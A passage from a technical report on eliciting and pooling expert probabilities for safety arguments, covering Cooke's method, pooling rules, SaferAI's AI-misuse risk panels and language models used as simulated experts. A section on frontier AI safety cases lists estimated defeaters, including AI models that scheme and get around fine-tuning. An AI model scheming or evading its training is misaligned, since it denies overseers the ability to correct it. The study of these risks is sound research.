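The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst calculates it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Each expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, except that experts whose calibration score falls below a chosen cutoff get no weight.

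Suppose ten true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across one expert's intervals, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 across an overconfident colleague's. Their calibration scores are 0.83 and about 0.002. Even if the colleague's ranges were half as wide, the final weights would barely change.

Cooke's model works fairly well for long lists because experts answer the same set of test questions however many quantities they assess. Lorenz and Fritz describe a study of melting ice sheets in which 22 specialists used this protocol to give three percentiles for each of 72 quantities. For a safety argument, the difficulty is finding test questions. An analyst can phrase a positive conditional as a frequency ("of the next 1,000 components that pass this suite, how many will have a fault?") and test the experts on earlier components. But few projects have records of what happened when a premise was false, so an expert's weight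 on the negative conditionals would depend on answers to a different kind of question.

The next table compares the work for an argument with 40 conditionals, assuming three rounds of Delphi and ten test questions for Cooke's model.

| Procedure | When the experts talk | How the answers combine | Numbers from each expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Only through anonymous summaries | Mean or median of the last round | 120 |
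| IDEA | Between two private rounds | Mean of the second round | 320 |
| SHELF | After one private round, for each question | The group agrees on one curve | 200, plus 40 group decisions |
| Cooke | Before answering, if at all | Average weighted by test results | 150 |

### Pooling the conditionals or the conclusions

The conditional probabilities in an argument feed into a single calculation. An analyst can average the experts' answers for each probability and run the calculation once, or run it separately with each expert's full set of answers and average the results. Farr, Ruggeri and Mengersen (2018), in *Prior and Posterior Linear Pooling for Combining Expert Opinions*, call these methods prior and posterior pooling, respectively.

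In an argument with two steps in a row, where the evidence is certain and each claim is false if its premise is false, confidence in the top claim is the product of the two positive conditionals. The figures below are invented.

| Expert A's answers | Expert B's answers | Pool each conditional first | Pool the top-level figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | (0.81 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.53 |
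| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | (0.45 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.45 |

In a two-step argument, the two methods differ by the covariance of the experts' answers, which is positive when the expert who is more confident about one step is also more confident about the other. The difference grows with the length of the argument. If expert A gives 0.95 at each of ten steps and expert B gives 0.75, pooling the conditionals first results in 0.20, while pooling the top-level figures results in 0.33.

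When one expert is generally more optimistic than another, it is better to pool the top-level figures. A and B disagree about how far to trust the whole argument, and 0.81 and 0.25 represent their positions accurately, while a single figure of 0.49 hides the disagreement. Pooling the conditionals first makes more sense when each expert is the better judge of a different step, because an expert's good answers about one step are then not tied to the same expert's poor answers about another.

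Farr and colleagues tried both methods on a network about how people find their way around airports, using answers from 99 survey respondents. Pooling first gave them a single network that they could query quickly, for instance by assuming a claim was true and seeing what else changed. Pooling last meant running 99 networks, but it showed how much the respondents differed. For one variable, individual results ranged from 0.2 to 1.0.

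When new evidence arrives, it also matters whether the experts' views are pooled before or after updating. *Direct Incorporation of Expert Opinion into Parametric Survival Models* shows, for medical data, that the two orders give different results under ordinary averaging. Suppose A gives a component a 0.9 chance of being correct, B gives it 0.1, and it passes a check that correct components are twice as likely to pass as faulty ones. Averaging first gives 0.5, which the pass raises to 0.67. Updating first gives 0.95 and 0.18, which average 0.56. The two figures would agree if the analyst also gave A more weight for having thought a pass more likely than B did. Logarithmic pooling, which for two equally weighted experts means multiplying their odds and taking the square root, gives 0.67 in either order.

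### Giving each expert only part of the argument

Giving each expert only the steps in their own field keeps out guesses that add little except noise, such as a metallurgist's about software verification. It also saves a lot of time. An argument of average published size could need 288 conditional opinions under Herd and colleagues' method. If six specialists divide the questions evenly and two people answer each one, each specialist answers 96 instead of 288.

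If each expert answers only some of the questions, no expert has a full set of answers, and the analyst has to pool the conditionals before calculating the probability of the top claim. Suppose A would give 0.9 at both steps and B would give 0.5 at both, but A answers only one step and B answers the other. The top claim gets 0.45, and the analyst can't tell from that figure that A would have put it at 0.81 and B at 0.25.

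Dividing the work can also break the argument where two fields meet, because specialists may interpret the same claim differently. An engineer may judge the support for "the software meets its specification" in one sense, while a safety assessor assumes it is true in another sense at the next step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling (2025)*, by researchers at the AI safety organisation SaferAI and elsewhere, warns that experts who estimate narrow parts of a scenario may each imagine a different mechanism, so that their combined estimates don't describe a coherent scenario. SaferAI therefore keeps the same experts for every quantity in a model, partly because estimating one quantity helps them estimate the next. A team that can't do this could at least have two specialists answer the questions for each technical step, and have everyone answer those for the few steps near the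 top of the argument that combine the fields.

### Fusing opinions when experts share evidence

If the experts give opinions instead of single probabilities, the analyst combines them the same way as when joining premises, using cumulative fusion if the experts have independent evidence and averaging fusion if they share evidence.

Suppose five experts have all read the same report on ten components, eight good and two bad, and each holds the opinion (0.67, 0.17, 0.17). Averaging fusion leaves this opinion unchanged. Cumulative fusion counts the report five times, as if it covered 50 components, and gives (0.77, 0.19, 0.04). Uncertainty falls from 0.17 to 0.04 even though the experts have no new evidence. The cumulative result would be correct if each expert had examined ten different components.

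Most panels have partly dependent evidence, because the experts share the project's documents but have had different careers. Jøsang mentions a hybrid operator for this situation. When the evidence consists of cases, an analyst can count the distinct ones. If two experts have read the same report on ten components, and each also knows of five that the other doesn't, there are 20 components in all. Cumulative fusion would give 30, and averaging fusion would give 15.

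Some other properties of these operators matter for panels:

- **Order.** Averaging two experts and then adding a third gives the third as much weight as the other two together. If two experts have seen eight good and two bad cases and the third has seen two good and eight bad, averaging all three at once gives an expected probability of 0.58, but averaging in pairs gives 0.50. The analyst therefore has to average the whole panel in one step.
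- **Conflict.** Averaging (0.9, 0, 0.1) with (0, 0.9, 0.1) gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). This looks like solid evidence that the claim is a coin toss, when really one expert is nearly sure it's true and the other is nearly sure it's false.
- **Zero uncertainty.** An opinion with no uncertainty overrides every opinion that has some. If one member of a panel answers a negative conditional with full disbelief, (0, 1, 0), that is the panel's answer, whatever the others think. A form that allows such answers lets one person decide the question.

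### Panels for AI risk models

In 2025, SaferAI ran panels to estimate a type of conditional probability that AI safety arguments often need: the probability of a harmful real-world event, given that an AI system can do a certain task in a test. These panels are a useful trial of the procedures because each study published its method and the disagreement it found.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group creates malware after its targeted phishing has succeeded. Earlier forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The experts estimated the chance if the group had full access to a language model, assuming in turn that each of five tasks was the hardest the model could solve. The five tasks came from Cybench,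 a set of 40 hacking exercises, and had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve.

Twenty experts received invitations, nine attended the two-hour online workshop, and seven stayed to the end. The researchers dropped the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question. The experts spent half of each 15-minute task reading and making a first estimate, five minutes discussing it in two separate groups, and the rest revising their estimate. They estimated that the models of the time raised the chance of success to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

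Most of that spread came from a split between the groups. For the fourth task, the three remaining members of one group gave 60%, 55% and 60%, and the two remaining members of the other each gave 33%. All five supposed the same premise, so they disagreed only about the inference. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that the exercises are tidy puzzles and real malware development is messy, so success at one is weak evidence about the other. This dispute is about a warrant, and more testing on similar exercises wouldn't settle it.

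If Murray and colleagues had run only one group, the experts would have seemed to agree on about 58% or about 33%, depending on the group. On the easiest task, one expert moved from 75% to 30% during the discussion. The published record doesn't show whether this person had misread the question or gave way to the others. Splitting a panel in two is an easy way to check whether discussion is pulling everyone towards one view.

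In the follow-up, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of complete attacks and used a human panel for one of them, ransomware aimed at small and medium-sized companies. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part. The model had ten quantities, each at five levels of AI capability, so every expert gave 50 estimates in each of two IDEA rounds. Each estimate consisted of four numbers, for a total of 400 per expert. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* puts the effort at up to a month of part-time work for one risk model. To save time, the panel did not estimate the effect of AI on any step that attackers already completed at least 85% of the time without it.

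An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the experts did not have to estimate the probability of a step given that an earlier one had failed. They estimated the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, and the model multiplied their estimates. This method is exact if success at one step implies success at all earlier steps, or if the earlier steps don't affect the next step's probability once the previous one has succeeded. Neither condition is guaranteed, because the study allows attackers to take the steps in a different order.

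To combine the panel's answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's answers, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. Like pooling the top-level figures, this avoids mixing different experts' answers in one calculation, but it also shows the spread of the totals.

The experts varied much more on open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than on probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Experts tended to give wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average, but the correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were no less sure when they disagreed with the group. One expert gave the same answer at every level of capability. Another gave a figure a third of the starting value printed on the form, even though the question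 was about how much AI would help. Software can easily flag errors like these while the expert is still available to explain them.

For now, Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on their exact figures. The other eight models needed thousands of further estimates, far more than a human panel could supply, so Murray and colleagues used language models to produce them.

### Fifty simulated experts

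*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes an early attempt to replace a panel with a language model. The researchers ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave each copy one of 40 roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst, and used a setting that made its answers more random than usual. Every copy gave a probability, saw a summary of the round, and answered again. The process stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points.

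The final figure was a weighted average that gave more weight to copies whose answers varied less between rounds. Taken literally, this rule would give infinite weight to a copy that gave the same number every time, even if that number was wrong. This is why Cooke's method weights experts by how well they answer questions with known answers.

The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. All were posted after the model's training data ended and have since resolved. The simulated panel gave less extreme probabilities than the website's human forecasters and was better calibrated, so events it called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time, although the humans had access to more recent news, in some cases by more than six months.

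Good calibration isn't enough, though. If 40% of a set of events happen, a forecaster who answers 40% for every event is perfectly calibrated, but the answers don't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. A safety argument needs answers that separate strong steps from weak ones.

The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight defeaters to a cyber safety case would hold. Seven estimates fell between 62% and 73%, including "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" at 71% and "developers are disincentivized from shutdowns" at 67%. The eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, was put at 19%. If the eight defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about 0.03%. The same paper found that even a small part of such a case needs 99.3% confidence in each component, so the argument would fail on these estimates unless developers first addressed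 the defeaters, as the researchers expect they would.

The wording makes the figures hard to interpret. A statement that risks "may" outpace monitoring is true on almost any reading and, unlike a Metaculus question, doesn't specify what will count as "yes". The similar answers to seven different doubts could reflect a general sense that each one sounds plausible.

### Agreement among copies of one model

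When the researchers repeated the whole procedure ten times, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points. They counted this consistency as a strength. It makes the result reproducible, but a panel of copies can be consistently wrong because they all learned from the same data.

A standard formula shows how little extra copies help. If each answer has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two answers have correlation ρ, the average of n answers has an error variance of

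σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If errors are independent, averaging 50 answers cuts the variance to a fiftieth of a single answer's. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging cuts the variance only to about 80%, which is what about 1.2 independent experts would achieve. Adding more copies of a model doesn't reduce the error they share, only the random part.

Lorenz and Fritz measured how much variety the roles add. On the ransomware questions from SaferAI's larger study, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same role on two different models differed by 4.8. After the copies had read a summary of the first round, the difference between roles shrank to 0.5 points, which made each panel look unanimous, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. In a separate test, replacing the five specialist roles with five identical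 "superforecasters" shifted the average by only 2 to 3 points.

Disagreement is somewhat more informative. In the Metaculus test, the 50 copies tended to vary more on the questions they got wrong, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Lorenz and Fritz recommend using the first-round spread and the difference between base models as signs of uncertainty, instead of the final spread. Their simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

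### How close the models come

Language models can now give probabilities similar to a human panel's. For the ransomware model, SaferAI assigned five roles to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of open-ended quantities were up to 70% lower, and the estimated increase in total risk could differ from the human estimate by more than a factor of ten.

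This can happen because errors compound when estimates are multiplied, so close agreement at every step can still leave a large difference in the final result. If estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack are each 70% too low, the estimated total damage is too low by a factor of 37. Even if seven probabilities are each only 6% too low, their product is 35% too low.

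The model also sometimes estimated that attackers would gain less from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though the question stated that this AI could solve all the easier ones too. The humans mostly avoided this inconsistency.

Agreement with humans is a weak test of a model when the humans disagree. Lorenz and Fritz repeated the malware pilot with GPT-5.1 and found that its estimates differed from those of the more worried human group by 5 percentage points on average. The two human groups were 16.6 points apart, so the model's estimates were close to those of only one side in an unresolved dispute.

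They therefore also tested the models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the simulated panel to estimate it from the other agents' scores. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about 5 or 6 points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for averaging the other scores. But most of this skill came from recognising the agents' names. Without the names and the benchmark's description, the panel's estimates had a slightly negative correlation with the true scores on two of the three benchmarks. A safety case often concerns a new system that isn't described in any training data, so the model would have to rely on the evidence the team gives it.

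The same study shows how a language model can expose a badly worded conditional. One question was how much a ransomware victim pays, given that the victim pays at all. The briefing listed a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000. Four out of five simulated experts on each model multiplied the two and started from $165,000, which is the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. When Lorenz and Fritz spelled out the condition and asked again, GPT-5.1's estimate was within 6% of the human median. Reconvening a human panel for one ambiguous sentence would have taken weeks, so it is sensible to test a questionnaire on a language model before experts see it.

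Models also do well at ordinary forecasting. Lorenz and Fritz cite 2024 work in which language models approached the accuracy of human crowds when they could search for news or when researchers combined several models. Forecasts eventually turn out right or wrong, so researchers can find out which models to trust, but most conditionals in a safety argument never resolve this way.

### Models that fill whole tables

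Some researchers have asked language models for every row of a conditional probability table, a task that overwhelms human experts. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) took 80 published networks, removed their probabilities and had several models estimate them from descriptions of the variables. Most of the models came closer to the published tables than assigning every outcome the same probability would, and they kept this advantage for variables with up to five parents.

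The results depended heavily on how the researchers obtained the probabilities. Asking about each outcome separately and scaling the answers to add up to 1 usually worked better than asking for the whole distribution at once. For a true-or-false claim, a model might answer 0.8 for "true" and 0.3 for "false", which scales to 0.73 and 0.27. Using the model's internal probability of writing the word "true" was worse than picking numbers at random, because it measures how likely that word is to come next rather than how likely the claim is to be true.

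Nafar and colleagues point out that beating an uninformed guess is a low standard for safety work. The models had trouble with some networks, including one about dust explosions in factories. The 80 networks were also public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

The study's most useful idea is to treat a model's answer as a starting point that data can correct. If the model gives a claim the probability q, and r cases support it while s cases count against it, the combined estimate is

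(αq + r) / (α + r + s),

where α says how many cases the model's answer is worth. This is the formula for the expected probability of an opinion, with the model's answer as the base rate and α as the prior weight W. Suppose a model gives a positive conditional of 0.8 and a team has seen two good components and one bad one. With the usual weight of 2, the estimate is (1.6 + 2) / 5 = 0.72, and the opinion still has an uncertainty of 0.4 to show how little evidence there is.

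In the experiments, combining a model's answers with only three samples gave better probability tables than 30 samples alone. The model's answers still helped with 1,000 samples, because some combinations of parent values are so rare that almost no data cover them. The rows of a safety argument's table where a premise is false often have almost no data either, so there is little to correct the model if it is wrong.

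*Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support (2026)* uses a panel of several simulated respondents, who answer the question for each cell of a probability table. The method drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. It then generates artificial cases from the finished network and refits the probabilities to them. Refitting can't make the probabilities more accurate, because the artificial cases add no information beyond the respondents' answers.

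Real records are a better check. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another (2026)* compares models' stated beliefs with conditional probabilities from a large US health survey, such as the chance that a person of a given age, weight and blood pressure has diabetes or prediabetes. It uses only combinations of characteristics shared by at least 100 respondents, so each reference figure is fairly reliable. A safety team with records of past components could test a language model the same way and, as in Cooke's model, use the scores to weight its other answers.

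## Choosing which judgments deserve expert time

An argument of average published size can need 288 conditional opinions under Herd and colleagues' method. A SHELF panel that spends 45 minutes on each would need 216 hours. Much of that time would go on numbers that hardly affect the top claim, so it makes sense to find out which ones matter before convening a panel.

### Rough answers first

Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, propose a way to choose which probabilities in a Bayesian network deserve more expert time. Experts first give a quick estimate of every probability, with a plausible range that should be too wide rather than too narrow. An analyst then runs a sensitivity analysis, varying each number over its range and recording how much the result changes. If a number has a large effect, the analyst refines it with a slower method, such as a panel or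 a search for data, provided that method could improve it at a reasonable cost. The analyst then repeats the cycle, because the improved numbers can change which of the others matter.

How much expert time a probability deserves depends on the width of its range as well as its influence on the result. In a fictitious medical example, Coupé and colleagues calculate the probability that a cancer patient falls into a coma. This result depends four times as strongly on one conditional probability as on another, with slopes of 0.12 and 0.03. But the first has a range of only 0.75 to 0.85, while the second could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.50. Over these ranges, the first changes the result by 0.012 and the second by 0.0135, so the second deserves slightly more attention.

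Coupé's doctoral thesis tests the procedure on a network about a heart defect in infants, which has 38 variables and 1,298 probabilities. The researchers filled in the network three times, using estimates from people with different levels of knowledge of the field. They then replaced the most influential numbers in the two less informed versions with the specialist's. After a limited number of replacements, the predictions were comparable to those of the network that used the specialist's numbers throughout, so the procedure can save a specialist's time. The test doesn't show whether the specialist's numbers were right, because the researchers compared the networks' predictions with each other and not with what happened to patients.

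### Which numbers move the top claim

Herd and colleagues' argument with goals G1 to G7 shows which judgments influence confidence in G1. Expressed as single probabilities, the partial-confidence evidence values are 0.95 for Sn1, 0.85 for Sn2 and 0.65 for Sn3. With every positive conditional at 0.975 and every negative conditional at 0, confidence in G1 is 0.805. The table shows the effect of changing one conditional at a time.

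| Step | Chance that the premise is false | Fall in G1 if the positive conditional is 10% lower | Rise in G1 if the negative conditional is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sn1 to G4 | 0.05 | 0.080 | 0.022 |
| G4 and G5 to G2 | 0.07 | 0.080 | 0.033 |
| Sn2 to G6 | 0.15 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| Sn3 to G7 | 0.35 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| G6 or G7 to G3 | 0.06 | 0.080 | 0.028 |
| G2 and G3 to G1 | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.087 |

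Four of these steps are each necessary for G1, so a 10% cut in any of their positive conditionals lowers confidence in G1 by 10%, to 0.724. The same cut lowers it by only about 3% on the link from Sn2 to G6 and 1% on the link from Sn3 to G7, because G6 and G7 are alternatives.

A negative conditional affects confidence in proportion to the chance that its premise is false, which is why setting the one for G1 to 0.5 raised confidence from 0.80 to 0.89 in the earlier calculation. Lower in the argument, the effect also depends on the steps above. Sn3 is seven times as likely to be false as Sn1, but its negative conditional matters only slightly more, because G6 usually holds whether or not G7 does.

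A change can't grow as it moves up an argument like this one. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) measures a premise's effect on a claim by the gap between the two conditionals, which is never more than 1. But a change can grow when it passes through Bayes' rule. Suppose only one component in ten is correct, and the test suite passes 99% of correct components and 5% of faulty ones. A pass then gives a probability of 0.69 that the component is correct. If the suite really passes 10% of faulty components, the probability is 0.52, a drop more than three times the size of the error in the pass rate. When a conditional comes from test rates, the analyst should therefore vary the rates themselves.

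How the premises combine can matter more than any of the conditionals. If a reviewer decided that the system needs both safety measures in G6 and G7, confidence in G1 would fall from 0.805 to 0.45. *Predictive Capability Maturity Quantification using Bayesian Network* (2020) includes such choices in its sensitivity analysis, along with the evidence and the conditionals, and ranks inputs by their effect in a bar chart called a tornado plot. In this argument, the experts should settle whether either measure is enough on its own before they discuss any number.

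### When to stop

*A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder* (Ng and Abramson, 2013) describes the purpose of a sensitivity analysis as finding the point beyond which more refinement brings little improvement. For a safety team, that point depends on the decision the team has to make.

Van der Gaag and Renooij (2013), in *Analysing Sensitivity Data from Probabilistic Networks*, calculate each number's admissible deviation, which is how far it can move before the most likely outcome changes. In the oesophageal cancer network, one number could rise from 0.02 to 0.17 without changing a patient's most likely stage, even though small changes in it had a large effect on the probabilities. For another patient, lowering a number from 0.05 to 0.048 changed the most likely stage, and possibly the treatment.

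A pass mark can also help show which judgments deserve expert time. Suppose the team will approve the system if confidence in G1 is at least 0.75 (the mark and the ranges below are invented). The positive conditional for the last step can fall from 0.975 to 0.91 before confidence in G1 drops below 0.75. The one from Sn2 to G6 can fall to 0.77, and the one from Sn3 to G7 can fall to 0.40, so experts don't need to debate whether the Sn3-to-G7 value is 0.90 or 0.98.

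Several numbers can be wrong at once, though, so the team should stop only when no combination of values within the ranges could change the decision. Raising any of the twelve conditionals can only raise confidence in G1, so the analyst can check this with two calculations, one with every number at the bottom of its range and one with every number at the top.

1. The experts give rough ranges of 0.90 to 1 for every positive conditional and 0 to 0.5 for every negative one. Confidence in G1 could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.99, so the team can't decide yet.
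2. The analyst varies one conditional at a time. Five of them move G1 by more than 0.08 each: the four positive conditionals on the path that G1 needs, and the negative conditional for G1 itself. None of the others moves it by more than 0.035.
3. A panel discusses these five and narrows the positive conditionals to 0.96–0.99 and the negative one to 0.2–0.4.
4. Confidence in G1 now lies between 0.78 and 0.96. The whole range is above the pass mark, so the team stops and leaves the other seven conditionals as they are.

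If the range still included the pass mark and the panel had nothing to add, the team would need better evidence or a stronger argument rather than more questions for the panel.

The two calculations are enough only if the analyst knows which end of each range is unfavourable. For a defeater, it is the top end. Other numbers may raise confidence in one branch and lower it in another. Rohmer's review of uncertainty in conditional probability tables covers methods for these harder cases, including credal networks, which use sets of probabilities throughout the calculation.

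Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, start from a given result and look for the smallest combined change, by a particular measure, that would produce it. Reaching the pass mark by changing only one positive conditional on the path to G1 takes a drop of almost 0.07, but a drop from 0.975 to 0.958 is enough if all four change together. A panel that is slightly too optimistic throughout could easily make an error of that size.

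Earlier studies suggested that rough probability estimates have very little effect on a Bayesian network's results, but van der Gaag and Renooij found strong effects in the cancer network and suspect that sensitivity varies by application. Sensitivity also varies with the evidence: before they entered any patient data, 206 of the network's 932 probabilities could affect the result, but for some patients as many as 826 could. A safety team should therefore repeat the sensitivity analysis when important evidence arrives, since it may make the result depend on conditional probabilities that previously had no effect.

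### One approver behind many branches

Hobbs and colleagues looked for weaknesses that spanned several branches of their railway argument. They tagged the evidence with the person who produced it, the person who approved it and the serial numbers of the equipment used. They also recorded each document's type, length, and submission and approval times. Another tag showed whether the approver had reviewed the content or only confirmed that others had followed the correct process. A Python program then searched for warning signs, such as a missing approval or one person approving many reports in a short time.

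One warning concerned a 29-page verification report. Jane Green had approved it 2 hours and 52 minutes after submission, which the program treated as too fast for a full review. The program then lowered confidence in everything else she had approved, including almost all the verification reports. Confidence in the top claim fell by 67.68%.

The people and documents in the example are made up, and Hobbs and colleagues don't state how much they reduced confidence in each report, so the exact percentage means little. The result does show that one approver can matter a great deal. The warning is weak evidence, since nearly three hours for 29 pages is about six minutes a page. It is best treated as a reason to check her work. If the reviews turn out to be unsound, the project can assign a second reviewer before it issues the safety case.

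Changing one link at a time would miss this kind of weakness. Suppose the same person approved Sn2 and Sn3 in Herd and colleagues' argument, and a doubt about this person halves confidence in whatever they approved. Halving confidence in Sn2 alone lowers confidence in G1 by 16%, and halving Sn3 alone lowers it by 6%. Halving both lowers it by 36%, far more than the sum of the two effects, because each measure was the backup for the other. The single-link analysis ranked these two branches as the least important in the argument.

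Coupé and colleagues also vary numbers in pairs, which would catch this example. But if one approver signed ten reports, the analyst needs to vary all ten together, and there are nearly 1.5 billion ways to choose ten items from the railway argument's 42 pieces of evidence. The analyst can use the tags to find which groups to test. The analyst can also use them to replace many questions with one, such as "how far can we rely on this person's reviews?", which may deserve more of the panel's time than any single report does.

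Hobbs and colleagues found it tedious to enter the tags by hand, but a real project could take most of them from the system that stores its documents. They also admit that people can get round the checks, for example when an approver waits two days before signing a report they haven't read.

### Using an answer more than once

Arguments often repeat the same pattern, such as one goal per hazard, each with the same kind of test, so a team can ask experts for the conditionals once and copy them. Diemert and Weber assume that only one step in five needs careful thought, partly because 21% of the steps in earlier analyses had needed a custom rule. Using defaults at the other steps cuts their estimate for the noisy models from 18 hours to 14. The time spent on the steps falls by more than half, but the total saving is modest because rating the evidence takes 11 hours either way.

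Reusing a number also repeats any error in it. If the 0.975 shared by all six steps of Herd and colleagues' example is 10% too high, correcting it everywhere lowers confidence in G1 from 0.805 to 0.50, while correcting it at a single step lowers confidence by at most 0.08. To test a reused number's influence, the analyst should therefore change it everywhere it appears. A conditional probability that has little effect at any one step may deserve a full panel if it appears at fifty.

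A team can reuse the rates at which a test suite passes correct and faulty components if the new product is likely to have similar faults. The probability that a component is correct after a pass also depends on the base rate of correct components, which may differ between products, so the team should store the pass rates and recalculate this probability for each product. Negative conditionals are particularly risky to reuse because they depend on why the premise is likely to be false, and a new project may fail its tests for different reasons.

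Conditions can also change while the argument stays the same. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has learned to handle traffic lights over many hours on American and European roads, then meets a horizontal Québec traffic light with square lamps or follows a truck that is carrying traffic lights. They describe the result as lower confidence in the evidence, but the driving records are as accurate as before, and rechecking them wouldn't reveal the problem. The step from those records to the claim that the car can handle traffic lights has weakened, so the team has to lower the positive conditional.

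It helps to write down the conditions under which an answer holds. Herd and colleagues suggest that when an argument crosses from one organisation to another, the conditional opinions can form part of the interface between them, with a supporting argument if needed. A supplier could then deliver a component with the conditional opinions and the conditions under which they hold. When a new version arrives, the team would reopen only the answers whose conditions have changed and recalculate confidence in the top claim. Poor maintenance can break a condition even if the design stays the same, so the team also has to check conditions in service.

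### Choosing the next question

*Elicitation for Decision Problems Under Severe Uncertainties* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Destercke, 2024) presents an algorithm that picks questions for an expert one at a time to inform a specific decision. The expert gives bounds instead of exact probabilities, such as "the chance is at least 0.2". The algorithm keeps every probability distribution that fits the answers so far, and it discards an option when another option has a better expected result under all of them. For each possible question, it works out the most informative answer the expert could consistently give and counts how many options would remain. It then asks the question that could leave the fewest options.

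One example is a choice between six investment funds whose returns depend on whether inflation is low, moderate or high. An expert has said that low inflation is at least as likely as either of the others, which rules out two funds. Asking for a lower bound on the probability of low inflation couldn't rule out any more funds. Asking for one on moderate inflation could rule out one more, and asking for one on high inflation could rule out two, so the algorithm selects the question about high inflation. The expert answers "at least 0.2", which eliminates one fund. The next question, about moderate inflation, could have left a single fund, but the expert again answers 0.2, which eliminates none. No answer to the remaining question could eliminate another fund, so the process stops with three left.

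The second question shows the weakness of judging questions by their best possible answer, which may be unlikely. The method can also end without a winner, as it does here. That result is still useful, because the team learns that this set of questions can't settle the matter.

By the same rule, the first question in the G1 example should be about the negative conditional for G1. With the rough ranges, the lowest possible confidence in G1 is 0.56. An answer of 0.5 would raise that to the pass mark of 0.75, and no other question could settle the decision on its own. The full algorithm would be impractical for a large argument without changes, because it works from a list of possible states, and the number of true-or-false combinations doubles with each added claim.

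*Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a related approach for questions about preferences, which is to choose the option that limits how much the decision maker could lose compared with the best choice. This could help a team that is unsure how to weigh a delay against the risk of an accident, but it doesn't supply the conditional probabilities.

Software already automates parts of this work. Socrates, the commercial tool in which Hobbs and colleagues built the railway argument, has its own sensitivity analysis, but they had to export the argument to their Python program to analyse the tags. They suggest a language model could do the scanning instead. Gattani (2023), in *Experimental Design using Bayesian Network Simulation-based Assurance Cases*, models assurance cases in GeNIe, a program for building Bayesian networks, and calculates the smallest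 number of experiments needed to reach a chosen level of confidence. A team could use this to decide how much more testing to pay for when the experts have nothing more to add.

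## How far the elicited numbers can be trusted

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, asked whether calculated confidence is a sound basis for deciding that a critical system can enter service. They reviewed twelve proposals from fifteen papers. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory, subjective logic or a related approach, and one uses weighted averages. In most of the papers, the only evidence was a worked example with a plausible result. This is weak evidence because many wrong formulas would also give a plausible result in a single example.

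Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the published examples from twelve proposals and alter them in ways that should have an obvious effect on confidence. They kept the original weights and formulas where they could, so that nobody could blame an odd result on misuse of the method. Nine of the proposals gave implausible results. The other three could not be tested this way, because two papers had no example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce and the third had one that was unsuitable for altering.

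### A hazard list that hardly matters

Zhao and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to assess the claim that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. One input is confidence that the hazard list is complete. In the published example, this input is 85% and the resulting confidence in safety is 89.5%. When Graydon and Holloway raised the input to 99.9%, confidence in safety rose to 90.0%. When they lowered it to 0.1%, which means near certainty that the list is incomplete, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

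The reason is that, in the conditional probability table, the probability that the premises are adequate is never below 0.8, even when the hazard list is incomplete. The other important input is a 90% chance that the engineers have eliminated the known hazards, so doubt about the hazard list alone can't lower confidence in safety below 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Zhao and colleagues called the table "very arbitrary" and wanted experts to discuss it in practice. The problem comes from a negative conditional, the value for an incomplete hazard list, which no expert had supplied.

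### A failed test, outvoted

The second case modifies an example by Duan and colleagues about an airport X-ray scanner. The top claim is that the designers have eliminated all causes of excess radiation. The software and a timer interlock support this claim, and the calculation joins them with a logical OR.

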